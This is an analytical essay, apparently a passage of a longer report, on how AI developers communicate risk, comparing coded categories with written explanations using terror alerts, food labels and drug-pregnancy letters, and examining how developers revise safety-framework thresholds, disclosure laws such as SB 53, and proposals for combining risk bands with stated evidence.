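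The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* points out that the government raised or lowered the level 17 times between 2002 and 2006 but never used green or blue. The Associated Press (2009) reported that the level had not changed since 2006, when the government raised it for aviation after the discovery of a plot to blow up airliners flying from Britain. For those three years, anyone who assumed that the national level was yellow would have been right every day and would have learned nothing by checking it.

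It was also unclear how people should respond to each colour. In May 2009, when the alert level was yellow, *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009), a page from the Department of Homeland Security, advised people to stay vigilant, report anything suspicious, and prepare an emergency kit and a family plan. This would have been reasonable advice at any level. Local governments had a more serious problem. According to OODA Loop, a security news site, their officials complained that the information sent with a raised alert was too vague, and that police and others had to scramble to work out which security measures to take.

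In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System*, the security writer Bruce Schneier contrasted the colours with DEFCON, the American military's five-level scale of readiness. He explained that military units have specific things to do each time the DEFCON level changes. He called the colours useless because they had no such procedures. Both scales have five levels, so the number of levels can't explain why one was more useful.

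In July 2009, DHS began a 60-day review of its colour-coded terror alert system by a bipartisan task force of 17 people, including mayors, governors, police executives and security experts. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes their conclusion that there was "indifference" to the system at best, and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. The members disagreed on whether to abolish the colours, but if the colours stayed, they wanted the normal level to be blue instead of yellow. The library blog post *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) reports that they also recommended three levels instead of five, with clearer definitions, and mentions complaints that the government had used the alerts as a political tool.

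The task force also wanted DHS to draw up criteria for issuing an alert or changing the level, a procedure for applying them to new information, and a way to tell the public its reasons. An extract on Security Debrief lists these as part of the "basic infrastructure" the system needed. This suggests DHS lacked adequate criteria for choosing a colour. If so, the colours were closer to undefined rating words than to coded categories, even though they came from a fixed set.

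DHS went further than the task force had and abolished the colours in 2011. Under the new National Terrorism Advisory System, it issues a detailed written alert when it has information about a specific or credible threat, as City of Miramar's *DHS Discontinues Color-Coded Alert System* explains. Each alert must label the threat "imminent" or "elevated", so the new system still has two categories. The meaning of "elevated" has changed, however. It used to describe the country on an ordinary day, but now DHS uses it only when it has information about a threat.

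There is little evidence on how well this has worked. Zuckerman (2012) says in the subtitle of *National Terrorism Threat Level*, a short paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, that nobody missed the colours. She reports that the FBI and DHS had just warned religious organisations and other groups in the United States about possible violence connected with unrest in Egypt and Libya. This warning was more useful than a colour for the whole country because it went to particular groups and gave a reason. She also counts 52 foiled Islamist plots since 2001, but the count doesn't show whether the alerts helped, since the police can stop a plot without warning anyone.

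The government could also have sent such warnings under the old system. DHS's description of it, *Homeland Security Advisory System*, lists written advisories about threats to particular targets and bulletins for less urgent information, in addition to the colours. So the main change in 2011 may have been that DHS stopped publishing a level when it had nothing specific to report. That probably did less harm than removing the pregnancy letters, because doctors had relied on them.

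AI categories have advantages that the colours didn't. OpenAI publishes criteria for High and Critical and applies them to particular models, whereas a colour described an entire country at a given time. A model's rating can also reasonably stay the same for as long as the model does, but a threat level has to change from day to day to be useful. A High rating obliges OpenAI to put safeguards in place, so within the company it works more like DEFCON. Outside the company, it is more like yellow, because it comes with no instructions for customers or local governments.

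### Colours and letters on food

Packaged food in the European Union has a table with seven values: energy, fat, saturated fat, carbohydrate, sugars, protein and salt. Comparing ten soups means reading 70 numbers and deciding whether less salt makes up for more sugar. Front-of-pack labels are meant to save shoppers this work. The best-known one in France, Nutri-Score, is a row of coloured letters from a green A to a red E, with the product's letter enlarged. The table stays on the packet, so shoppers get both the letter and the numbers.

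*Effects of front-of-pack labels on the nutritional quality of supermarket food purchases* (Dubois, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of Nutri-Score and three other labels in 60 supermarkets. The researchers put 1.9 million labels on 1,266 products in four food categories, then analysed almost 1.7 million purchases. They measured the purchases' nutritional quality with a score developed for Britain's Food Standards Agency, which counts energy, sugar, saturated fat and salt against a product and fibre, protein, fruit and vegetables in its favour.

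Nutri-Score was the most effective of the four. It increased purchases of products in the healthiest third of their category by 14%, but had no effect on purchases of products of medium or low nutritional quality, or of products without a label.

Dubois and colleagues found that the labels' effects were, on average, 17 times smaller than in comparable laboratory studies. The laboratory studies may still have been right about whether people understood the labels. People in a laboratory have little to look at besides the label and may guess what the researchers are interested in. Shoppers also think about price, taste and what their children will eat, and often buy what they bought last week.

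Effects may also be smaller outside the experiments with AI documents, in which people read a card or a report because researchers had asked them to. If a difference detectable with 175 people per group were 17 times smaller in real use, detecting it would take 17² = 289 times as many people, or about 50,000 per group. The shrinkage for AI documents could be much smaller or larger than for food labels, but a form that does well in an experiment may make little difference to people who barely look at it.

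The trial also added a code without removing the table. Shoppers in every supermarket could still turn the packet over and read the table, so the results can't show what would happen if a code replaced it.

A letter code is easier to produce for food than for AI. A laboratory can measure how much sugar is in a biscuit, and a formula can turn the measurements into a letter without anyone's judgement. AI developers have no such formula for deciding whether a model gives a novice "meaningful" help. Shoppers can also choose another product from the same shelf, and if they ignore a red E, the effect on health is small and falls mostly on them. If a company ignores a warning about a dangerous model, people who never used it may be harmed, and governments can't rely on buyers' choices to prevent that, however clear the label is.

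### When did each form work better?

The time people had seems to have mattered more than their expertise. Allergists are trained to understand a summary of human and animal studies, but about half of those who answered the survey still found the new summaries too detailed or unclear for regular use. Ruta Nonacs, the psychiatrist who wrote the MGH article about the survey, strongly praises the letters' simplicity because a busy doctor could look one up in a moment. Shoppers have even less time for each decision.

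People do read text when they have a question about one particular drug. The German website Embryotox has a written fact sheet for each drug, with a coloured label, such as green or red, to show how safe the drug is in pregnancy. In *Use of the Online Portal “Embryotox” in Routine Health Care*, a survey of 14,562 users, two thirds said that a fact sheet had changed their view of a drug's risk, and most of these now thought the risk was lower. Doctors were more likely than patients to keep their original view (47% compared with 30%). About a quarter of users who read a fact sheet with a red label thought the drug was less risky than they had before, perhaps because they had expected worse. The survey relied on self-reports, and it can't separate the effects of the colour and the text because users saw them together.

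Codes are also more useful when people have many things to compare. A shopper may choose between dozens of products, while a doctor usually considers a few drugs for one patient and can spend longer on each. With the terror alerts, the public could compare only today's colour with yesterday's. In AI, a regulator deciding which of thirty models to examine first is more like the shopper. A biosecurity specialist who reviews one model for a month is more like someone looking up a single drug, and would lose a lot of useful detail if the developer published only a category.

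People may prefer a form simply because they are used to it, which complicates the comparison. Most of the pharmacists interviewed for *Medications and pregnancy* wanted to keep letter categories or combine them with text, partly because the letters were familiar. AI safety categories are only a few years old, and developers have already redefined several of them, so readers have had less chance to get used to them.

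Whether a category came with a clear instruction also made a difference. The pregnancy letter with the clearest instruction was X, which meant that the drug should not be used in pregnancy. Three commenters asked FDA to keep a similar category. FDA refused, but it kept the instruction for drugs that are unsuitable for all pregnant women. Manufacturers must state it in the contraindications section, in the highlights at the start of the labelling, and at the beginning of the pregnancy summary.

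## How does each form fare when its author has a stake in the result?

Unlike a drug company, an AI developer chooses the category or words that describe its own result. An unfavourable result can lead to a delayed release, extra safeguards or bad publicity.

With a coded category, these consequences depend on which side of a line the model falls, so the developer has a reason to move the line or put off deciding. Suppose the invented developer would need three months to build the filters that Level 2 requires. It could redefine "meaningful help" as enough help for a novice to succeed without an expert, which would probably put the model back in Level 1. Or it could call 7 successes against 4 too few to judge, order a larger trial, and release the model while the trial runs. The developer's current definition guards against this second option, because a danger it can't rule out already counts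 as Level 2.

Free text has no category boundary to move, but the developer can make the model look safer a little at a time. It could open the paragraph with the filters instead of the test results and leave out that the novice trial lasted only two weeks. It could also write that the model does not "substantially" increase the risk, which nobody can disprove without knowing how much is substantial. Outsiders who see the evidence can catch some of this, as METR did when it accepted Anthropic's "very low" risk estimate but not the reasons for it.

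Developers don't always give in to these pressures. OpenAI and Anthropic have both put models in higher categories as a precaution, even though this put them at some disadvantage. But readers need to be able to tell when a developer has given in.

### Visible breaches and movable lines

A precise rule makes even a trivial breach visible. Anthropic's first policy called for tests every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. If the policy had only promised to test "regularly", nobody could have identified the delay as a breach. In Zvi Mowshowitz's view, the point of Anthropic's numbered safety levels was to make the company either do what it had agreed to do, even if that proved expensive, or admit that it hadn't. He says that a developer that only has to convince itself with a safety argument can always do so if enough is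 at stake.

However, a developer can also rewrite the rule. In the same update that disclosed the three-day delay, Anthropic lengthened the testing interval to six months. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent testing over thorough testing. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic widened the group of insiders those safeguards did not have to stop. It reasoned that a way around the filters, which many people could use, was more likely to lead to a biological or chemical catastrophe than theft of the model was.

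Both explanations are plausible, but in each case Anthropic relaxed a rule around the time it took effect or proved hard to keep. Anyone reading only the new text would have found the company fully compliant. A developer can also remove a limit entirely, as OpenAI did when it dropped "Low" and "Medium", since "Medium" had been its limit for release.

### How many changes do developers announce?

A rewritten rule does less damage if readers know it has changed. To measure how often they could find out, *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of companies' safety frameworks with what the companies published about each revision. The collection contains 43 versions from twelve developers, plus nine related documents. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven of the developers.

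Zhu counted a change as material if it altered what a commitment covered, its threshold, who had to act, how strongly it bound the company, what the company would disclose, or what followed from a result. Replacing "will" with "may" would count, but rewording a sentence without changing its force would not. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction.

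xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. The other eight revisions contained 392 material changes:

| What the company's account told readers | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The commitment or type of commitment, and the direction of the change | 140 | 36% |
| The commitment or its type, but not the direction or substance | 134 | 34% |
| Nothing about it | 118 | 30% |

Google DeepMind's threshold for AI research belongs in the middle row. In version 3.0 of its framework, released in September 2025, the company dropped the earlier example of a doubling and kept only a comparison with "historical rates". It announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions, but not that it had removed the number from this one. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite provides an example for the bottom row, where the company silently dropped its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger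 safeguards. Meta was more open about a larger change, stating in its changelog that a High rating now meant "Deploy with mitigations" instead of "Do not release".

Changes to thresholds and test triggers matter most for coded categories. Companies left 18% of these changes out of their accounts and mentioned another 42% only in general terms.

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and if those are counted as changes, the share falls to slightly under half.

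The companies also described weakenings less precisely than strengthenings, failing to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. They left out the two kinds entirely at similar rates (33% and 30%), so the difference comes mostly from weakenings that they described only in general terms. Zhu doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide them, since changelog writers may be more interested in the new measures they designed.

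The coding is the study's main weakness. Zhu wrote the rules and settled the disputed cases, and the other coders were all versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies in the study. On a sample of 50 commitments, two of these models agreed closely with Zhu about what had changed, but less about how well the company had announced it. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was about 0.6 for the announcement ratings. Krippendorff recommends at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions.

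The share of changes that companies did not fully identify seems fairly reliable. It fell only from 67% to 64% when Zhu rechecked the disputed cases, while the share they did not mention at all fell from 53% to 30%. Both shares also depend on how finely one counts, and the 64% becomes 49% if each section of a framework counts as one unit. Zhu had no figures from other industries, so we can't tell whether AI companies are unusually bad at this.

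The study examined rules, not verdicts on models. Readers can compare two versions of a threshold, but a similar study of "low" or "very low" would be hard, because a company can start using an undefined word for a larger risk without editing any text.

### Anthropic's two reworded thresholds

Between its risk reports of February and August 2026, Anthropic reworded its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons. Reaching the research threshold could cost Anthropic money, because a model that does so counts as "highly capable". Anthropic promises that if it has such a model and is clearly ahead of its competitors, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risk.

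In February, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) set this threshold at double the 2018 to 2024 pace of progress. In April, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) clarified that doubling researchers' productivity was not enough. The threshold would be met if the models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also be met if AI progress was twice as fast as it would have been without significant help from AI, and automation was plausibly a large part of the reason.

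In July, Anthropic made the second route harder by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress before AI made significant contributions. Suppose that progress on some index of AI capability peaked at 10 points a year before then. The easy gains have since run out, so researchers would now manage only 6 points a year without AI, but they manage 12 with it. That meets the April test, because 12 is twice 6, but not the July test, which requires 20.

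Anthropic explained that in that case AI would only be offsetting a slowdown, so there might be no reason to expect progress to speed up further. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and admitted that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

There is little sign that Anthropic gained much from this change. In August, according to The Next Web, it said AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, which suggests it was also below the April threshold. In November, it announced that it had met the harder threshold.

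Anthropic changed the weapons threshold in May, saying only that the new version would fit the danger better.

| | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model does | Significantly helps a team | Substitutes for expertise that only some hundreds of specialists have |
| Whom it helps | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
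| Possible damage | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

The new version is harder to reach in one way, since a model can help a great deal without replacing a world-class specialist, but easier in another, since the weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19. Zhu's rules would count a mixed change like this as a weakening.

The threshold's wording may have affected the August verdict. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give the relevant people significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold. "Significant uplift" is close to what the February version required. Under that version, the verdict might have depended on whether the models could help make something far worse than COVID-19, and readers don't know what Anthropic would have concluded.

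Mowshowitz finds the new research threshold harder to follow but acceptable. He worries more about the weapons threshold because it covers only one way AI could help. A model might, for example, make existing experts much faster without replacing any. He also says he no longer takes such thresholds literally. He would expect the company to change the threshold or find another way to ignore the result if a model crossed it but seemed harmless, and to act anyway if a model stayed below it but was obviously dangerous. He thinks developers should honour a threshold even when they believe a result "should not count", because that is the purpose of committing in advance.

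### Is it honest to fix a bad threshold?

Anthropic can reply that its early thresholds were badly drawn and that keeping them would have been worse than changing them. Its 2023 policy set one for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. The company later said it had included this threshold partly to have something in place while it learned more about the danger. In 2024, it concluded that the level of ability it had described didn't justify ASL-3 safeguards, and it made the threshold a checkpoint for further testing. If that judgement was right, keeping the old rule would have used up staff and money on the wrong danger.

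Fixing a definition can also leave a developer with less freedom. The February research threshold could be read in two ways, and until the April version removed the ambiguity, Anthropic could have waited for its results and then picked the more convenient reading.

But a poorly drawn threshold can still be worth keeping. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic's post about the 2026 rewrite of its policy, reports that the ASL-3 standard proved feasible overall. It also credits the first policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks within months.

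Mowshowitz accepts that developers must sometimes relax their rules, because otherwise they would only write weak ones. But he wants them to require much better evidence before doing so, especially when a model is about to cross a threshold. By this standard, the 2024 change is easier to defend than the change to the weapons threshold. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as substantially uncertain in February 2026, and three months later it changed the definition with one line of explanation.

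Who approves a change also matters. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Since April 2026, the trust has also been able to request an outside review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the August report.

Anthropic could answer much of the criticism by reporting whether its models meet the old wording as well as the new. METR did something similar when it reviewed Anthropic's February chapter on automated research. It published one version of the review about the text it originally received and another about the corrections it expected, along with the differences between the two.

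### What the law requires

The European Union and California now have rules about safety frameworks. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes close to requiring coded categories. For the severe risks it covers, a company that signs must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. For some risks, the company may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable.

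The scale must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached, so that a company always has a higher tier left to report. Astra has reached the top of OpenAI's published two-level cybersecurity scale, for example, so that scale alone would no longer meet the condition. But each company still writes its own tiers and can change them.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities. Developers may use several tiers of thresholds but don't have to.

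SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban does not apply to good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

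To count as catastrophic under the California act, a risk must, among other things, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Anthropic's scaling policy uses "catastrophic" only for much larger disasters, such as threats to human existence, and the company deals with the legal definition in separate documents. A statement that catastrophic risk is very low could therefore be true under Anthropic's definition but false under California's.

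Both sets of rules also cover revisions. Under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Under the EU code, a company must keep a changelog that explains how and why its framework changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu argues that a company could satisfy either rule with the kind of general explanation that left so many changes unclear, and proposes requiring developers to list every material change and its direction. Companies did not fully identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67% in the five after it, but eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect.

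### Could liability encourage vague wording?

There seems to be no direct evidence on whether the ban on false statements makes developers write more vaguely, so the argument that it does is an inference. The attorney general could prove "Level 1" false by showing that the model gave novices meaningful help, but would have to establish what "low" meant before proving it false. Even a disaster wouldn't prove "low" false, since unlikely events sometimes happen. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer "low" over a defined category, and "we aim to" over "we will" in a framework. A precautionary classification would also be fairly safe, because it is hard to prove that a company could have ruled a danger out.

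But the act covers misleading statements as well as false ones. A developer that called a risk low and left out a bad test result might have misled readers even if every sentence was true. The exception for reasonable statements made in good faith should protect a developer that published its evidence and turned out to be wrong. Both provisions give developers a reason to write more and to be more specific. The net effect will probably depend on how courts treat words such as "low".

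Some changes fit the idea that legal risk leads companies to soften their wording, though there are other possible explanations. In June 2026, xAI replaced its numerical limit on dishonesty with a general statement that it applies "risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. The new wording is close to that of the EU code, so xAI may have copied it from the code rather than chosen it to reduce legal risk.

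Anthropic's promises have also become less binding. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The company now lists many of its plans as goals in a separate roadmap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, notes that missing a goal would "reflect poorly" on the company but that the goals are "no hard commitments". Mowshowitz asks whether Anthropic chose goals rather than commitments to avoid violating SB 53 or New York's similar RAISE Act, but offers no evidence. Anthropic explains the change by saying that one company can't do enough alone.

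The law may also have produced some firmer wording. In a compliance framework that closely follows the text of SB 53, Anthropic promises to publish a changelog as well as the justification the act requires. However, it has withdrawn the framework's three earlier versions, so readers can't check the changelog against them.

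## How can a category and a written explanation be combined?

Publishing both a category with a fixed criterion and the reasons for choosing it makes it harder for a developer to slant a verdict unnoticed. The IPCC does something similar when it gives a finding both a likelihood and a confidence level. Researchers' proposals for AI differ in whether they would standardise the size of the risk, the skills that count as warning signs, the rating of the argument, or the facts reported about each test.

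### What the proposals would standardise

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from a meeting of experts at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, proposes that all companies group risks by size into similar tiers, defined where possible as an X% chance of Y harm. In one example, a 1% chance of serious harm is acceptable and a 5% chance is not.

To place a model in a tier, a developer would have to estimate every step from the model to the harm, including how capable the likely attackers are. Governments would supply some of this information, since AI companies are badly placed to assess malicious groups. The developer would assign a provisional tier before training, based on the planned data and computing power. It would check the tier again during training and after release, when a new way around the filters could move the model into a higher tier.

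Caputo and colleagues think cybersecurity suits this approach because there are records of past attacks. They also expect AI to break into weak systems before strong ones, so minor incidents should provide data before major ones happen. For risks that nobody can quantify, they would describe each tier with a scenario, with the full disaster as the top tier and partial versions of it as lower tiers. If that didn't work either, they would fall back on capability levels like those companies use now.

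*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes to keep grading capability, but in smaller steps, using a standard list of precursory capabilities. These are skills a model must have before it can do something more dangerous. For example, a model probably can't guide a novice through growing a virus if it can't work out why a laboratory step failed. Testers can check for a narrow skill more easily than they can judge whether help is "meaningful", and readers could see how many of the necessary skills a model already has.

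Under Pistillo's proposal, a company would write a safety case for every new system at set points in its development and release, whatever skills the system had. The company would pause development or release if it found any of the listed skills in the system and couldn't argue convincingly that the system was safe. If writing the safety case showed that the planned safeguards were too weak, the company would also have to strengthen its framework.

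A safety case usually supports a yes-or-no claim, such as that releasing a system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends adding a diagram for executives and regulators who may have little technical training. The diagram would rate the quality of the evidence and the argument, rate the degree of scientific agreement, and give a numerical level of confidence. The paper compares this number to a weather forecaster's record. If a forecaster's predictions of sunshine are wrong one time in 20, people can be 95% confident in the next one.

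The diagram would come with a short text. The assessor could also sign a statement explaining why they accept the claim, which doubts they explored and what evidence could disprove it. Barrett and colleagues would define "unacceptable risk" as a probability, above a stated threshold, of losing a stated amount of money or number of lives. They would count scientific agreement as high only if the assessors had different incentives and outsiders such as regulators had reviewed the case thoroughly.

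*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, comes with a three-page template. A developer fills in which results would rule a danger in or out, how human experts scored, how uncertain the scores are, and any notable disagreement about what the scores mean. The template covers only the quality of reporting, so a developer could fill it in perfectly for a very dangerous model.

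Some details are too sensitive to publish. STREAM proposes that the developer show them to an independent body and publish a statement from that body. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, sorts information about biological tests into three tiers. Developers can usually publish their main findings and a study's limitations, but would share complete threat models only within trusted networks and keep a model's specific vulnerabilities private.

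When Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to reports by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, they found that 16 of its 23 criteria were at least partly met by one or more of the reports. None of the reports met the other seven, one of which was to give an example question. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether these tested simple recall or planning. The companies could also learn from each other. Google DeepMind gave the margin of error for its virology scores but no expert scores to compare them with, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the exercise shows what the template would add but not whether companies would fill it in.

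Outsiders can reconstruct some of this structure, but it takes a lot of work. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues propose diagrams that link each claim in a system card to its evidence and to the safety requirement it supports. They found 74 claims in OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and traced them to 22 requirements that OpenAI had left implicit. Of these claims, 29 concerned biological and chemical capabilities, while the requirement about users becoming emotionally dependent on the model rested on a plan for future research. Agreeing on the claims alone took the three experts about ten hours of meetings. OpenAI could have published such links much more easily, since it presumably knew why it had included each claim.

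### Rewriting "very low but not negligible"

Suppose the invented developer, whose model answered 46 of 100 troubleshooting questions, had described the biological risk from the model as "very low but not negligible". It could replace this description with a short form that uses parts of all these proposals.

The scale and all the numbers in the form are invented. The scale has four bands for the chance that a named event happens within a year. Band 1 is below 1 in 100,000, Band 2 is 1 to 10 in 100,000, Band 3 is 10 to 100 in 100,000, and Band 4 is anything higher.

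| Field | Rewritten verdict (all numbers invented) | What the field adds |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A person or group without specialist training uses the released model, with its filters on, in a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people | Readers know what the risk is a risk of, and that the verdict counts the filters |
| Period | The 12 months after release | Readers can compare the figure with other yearly risks and know when it expires |
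| Baseline | Only attacks that would have failed with search engines and other companies' current models | Readers know that this is marginal risk, not absolute risk |
| Level | 1 to 10 in 100,000 (Band 2 of 4) | Readers learn the size of the risk and can sort models by it |
| Confidence | Low: we see more than a 25% chance that another year of testing would move the model to a different band | Readers can tell a small risk from a poorly understood one |
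| Main findings | With the model, 7 of 20 novices succeeded, compared with 4 of 20 without it, which could be chance. The filters stopped 970 of 1,000 dangerous requests | Critics can dispute the evidence |
| What would change the rating | We will move the model up a band if a trial with 200 novices shows a success rate at least 15 percentage points higher with the model, or if outside testers get more than 100 of 1,000 dangerous requests past the filters | The developer can't decide after seeing a bad result that it doesn't matter |

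The developer could derive the level from three further invented estimates. It might see a 10% chance that such a group tries to use the model for an attack within the year, and a 10% chance that the group gets past the filters. The second figure is higher than the 3% of requests that got through in testing because a determined group can keep trying. Finally, there might be a 0.3% chance that the model's help then turns a failure into an attack on this scale. Multiplying these gives

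0.10 × 0.10 × 0.003 = 0.00003,

or 3 in 100,000. If the developer publishes the three estimates, a critic who thinks the group would get past the filters half the time can work out that the risk is 15 in 100,000, which is in Band 3. Nobody can do this with "very low but not negligible".

The confidence grade needs its own field because readers can easily mistake missing evidence for reassuring evidence. In *LITMUS* (2026), Tirupathi, Daly and colleagues present a program that makes risk cards for AI products, matching each product with risk categories and citing published evidence. The program's verdict on whether a risk is relevant is either "supporting" or "contradicting", and it treats undecided evidence as contradicting.

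Seeing the evidence next to the verdict also helps. In one test, the program assessed the risk that a model for forecasting house prices was not capable or reliable enough. It decided that the evidence contradicted this risk because it had found papers on very accurate models. But the researchers had based the test on Zillow, a property company that closed a division because of inaccurate price predictions. The verdict alone would have misled a reader, who could have objected after seeing the papers that the accuracy of other people's models is weak evidence about this one.

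The developer could still slant the form by choosing two flattering findings. Requiring one of them to count against the rating would make this harder. The trial in the last row also has to be large enough that chance is unlikely to explain a gap between the groups. In the original trial, a gap of 15 percentage points was a difference of only three people. If about a quarter of novices succeed with or without the model, a gap of 15 points or more between two groups of 100 arises by chance only about one time in fifty.

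### Are such numbers false precision?

Nobody has observed enough AI-assisted pandemics to calculate how often they happen, so a figure such as 3 in 100,000 could look far more scientific than it is. Barrett and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to calculate confidence in a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The argument had seven elements that all had to hold, so a developer would need to be about 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95). When they gave the elements hypothetical confidence levels of 60% to 90%, confidence in the conclusion was 17%.

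A full safety case has many more elements, so Barrett and colleagues expect the calculated confidence could easily fall close to zero. They conclude that these numbers are useful for comparisons but not as absolute values. In their example, resolving one doubt would raise confidence from 17% to 25%, while resolving another would raise it only to 20%. A developer could use this comparison to decide which doubt to investigate first, even without believing any of the three figures.

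In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn that scores can hide uncertainty and lead to "premature closure", in which people settle on a simple score even though the harm could happen in many ways. They consider it an open problem how to present estimates that are useful for decisions and still show the uncertainty.

A developer who writes "very low" is also making an estimate, but readers can't see what it is. The developer can avoid false precision by giving a wide enough range. Suppose each of the three invented estimates could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, they typically combine to a factor of 2^√3, or about 3.3, which gives a range of 0.9 to 10 in 100,000. This is almost exactly Band 2. If all three are wrong in the same direction, the factor is 2³ = 8, and the range is 0.4 to 24 in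 100,000, which reaches into Bands 1 and 3. The developer doesn't know which range is closer to the truth, which is a good reason to call its confidence low.

Caputo and colleagues recommend a safety buffer so that a borderline model doesn't end up in too low a tier. The buffer would be larger where measurements are less exact and where the tier is more dangerous. Here, the developer could publish Band 2 as its estimate but apply the safeguards for Band 3.

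Barrett and colleagues suggest that a developer could also make a more modest claim, such as that the chance of a loss above a certain size is no more than Z%, instead of claiming that there is no unacceptable risk. High confidence in the more modest claim may be easier to justify because it already allows for some chance of disaster.

Ziosi and colleagues describe a method for making such estimates in cybersecurity. Researchers break an attack into steps, estimate what happens without AI, use test results to judge how much AI changes each step, and combine the results. Researchers have applied the method to nine models of cyber risk. This shows that people can produce such estimates, but not that they are accurate. There is much less data on rare catastrophes, so those estimates would depend heavily on expert judgement.

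After a year, readers would know almost nothing more about whether 3 in 100,000 was right, but they can check some of the estimates behind it. If the developer predicts that outside testers will get 30 of 1,000 dangerous requests past its filters, and they get 200 through, readers should trust its other estimates less. STREAM already includes an item on predictions of near-term performance. For some dangers, such as losing control of an AI system, even a very wide range might be a guess. In those cases, the form should allow the developer to write "we cannot estimate this" and use a tier based on a scenario or a capability.

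### Will readers look only at the code?

The FDA's letter categories for drug risk in pregnancy influenced even doctors who had the full text in front of them. A developer therefore can't assume that a good explanation under "Band 2" will correct a wrong impression that the category creates.

A combined format can put the most important information where people who read only the code will see it. For example, "1 to 10 in 100,000 a year, low confidence (Band 2)" is short enough for a news story to quote in full. Wintle and colleagues found that a range printed next to a word helped readers far more than a link to a table. This supports keeping the number next to the code, though nobody seems to have tested whether readers would also notice and understand the confidence grade.

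The developer could also report the estimate and the precaution separately, as "estimated Band 2, safeguards for Band 3", instead of using one label for both, as OpenAI does with "High". A regulator who wanted to know which safeguards were due could then sort models by the second band, while a researcher counting dangerous models could use the first.

Different readers may also need different versions. *Evaluation Cards* describes a reporting system that shows the same test results one way to researchers and another way to everyone else. The system covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, so this is feasible on a large scale, but it reports scores rather than verdicts on risk.

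Barrett and colleagues prefer diagrams to text for busy decision-makers. They also advise stating, for example, a 10% chance that the harm happens instead of a 90% chance that it doesn't, because people may take more risks when they read the more positive version. They did not test their own diagram on readers, and they recommend using such visuals only in a randomised trial, with the designers kept out of the feedback rounds. The supermarket study of the Impact Assessment Card comes closest to such a trial, but it didn't separate the effect of the coloured risk bar from that of the text.

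### Would a common scale fix definitions too early?

Pistillo raises this objection to his own proposal. Researchers don't understand AI capabilities very well, and experts may disagree about which skills lead towards catastrophe. A standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) usually takes about three years to develop, whereas OpenAI's top cybersecurity rating went from High to Critical in seven months of 2026, so a list of skills could be out of date before the committee finished it.

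He replies that companies could begin with the skills they already agree on, working through the Frontier Model Forum, and leave the rest to formal standards bodies. SERT, which measures the energy efficiency of computer servers, is a precedent. An industry consortium developed it, and it later became part of an international standard.

MLex's *NIST seeks input on draft version of US AI documentation standards* (2026) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, announced in July 2026 a first draft of templates for describing AI datasets and models. NIST calls this a "zero draft", and CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation* explains that NIST wants to speed up standards by involving people early. Comments were open until 16 September. STREAM is also only at version 1, and Reed and colleagues tried it out partly to learn which items were hard to meet, so that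 later versions could be better.

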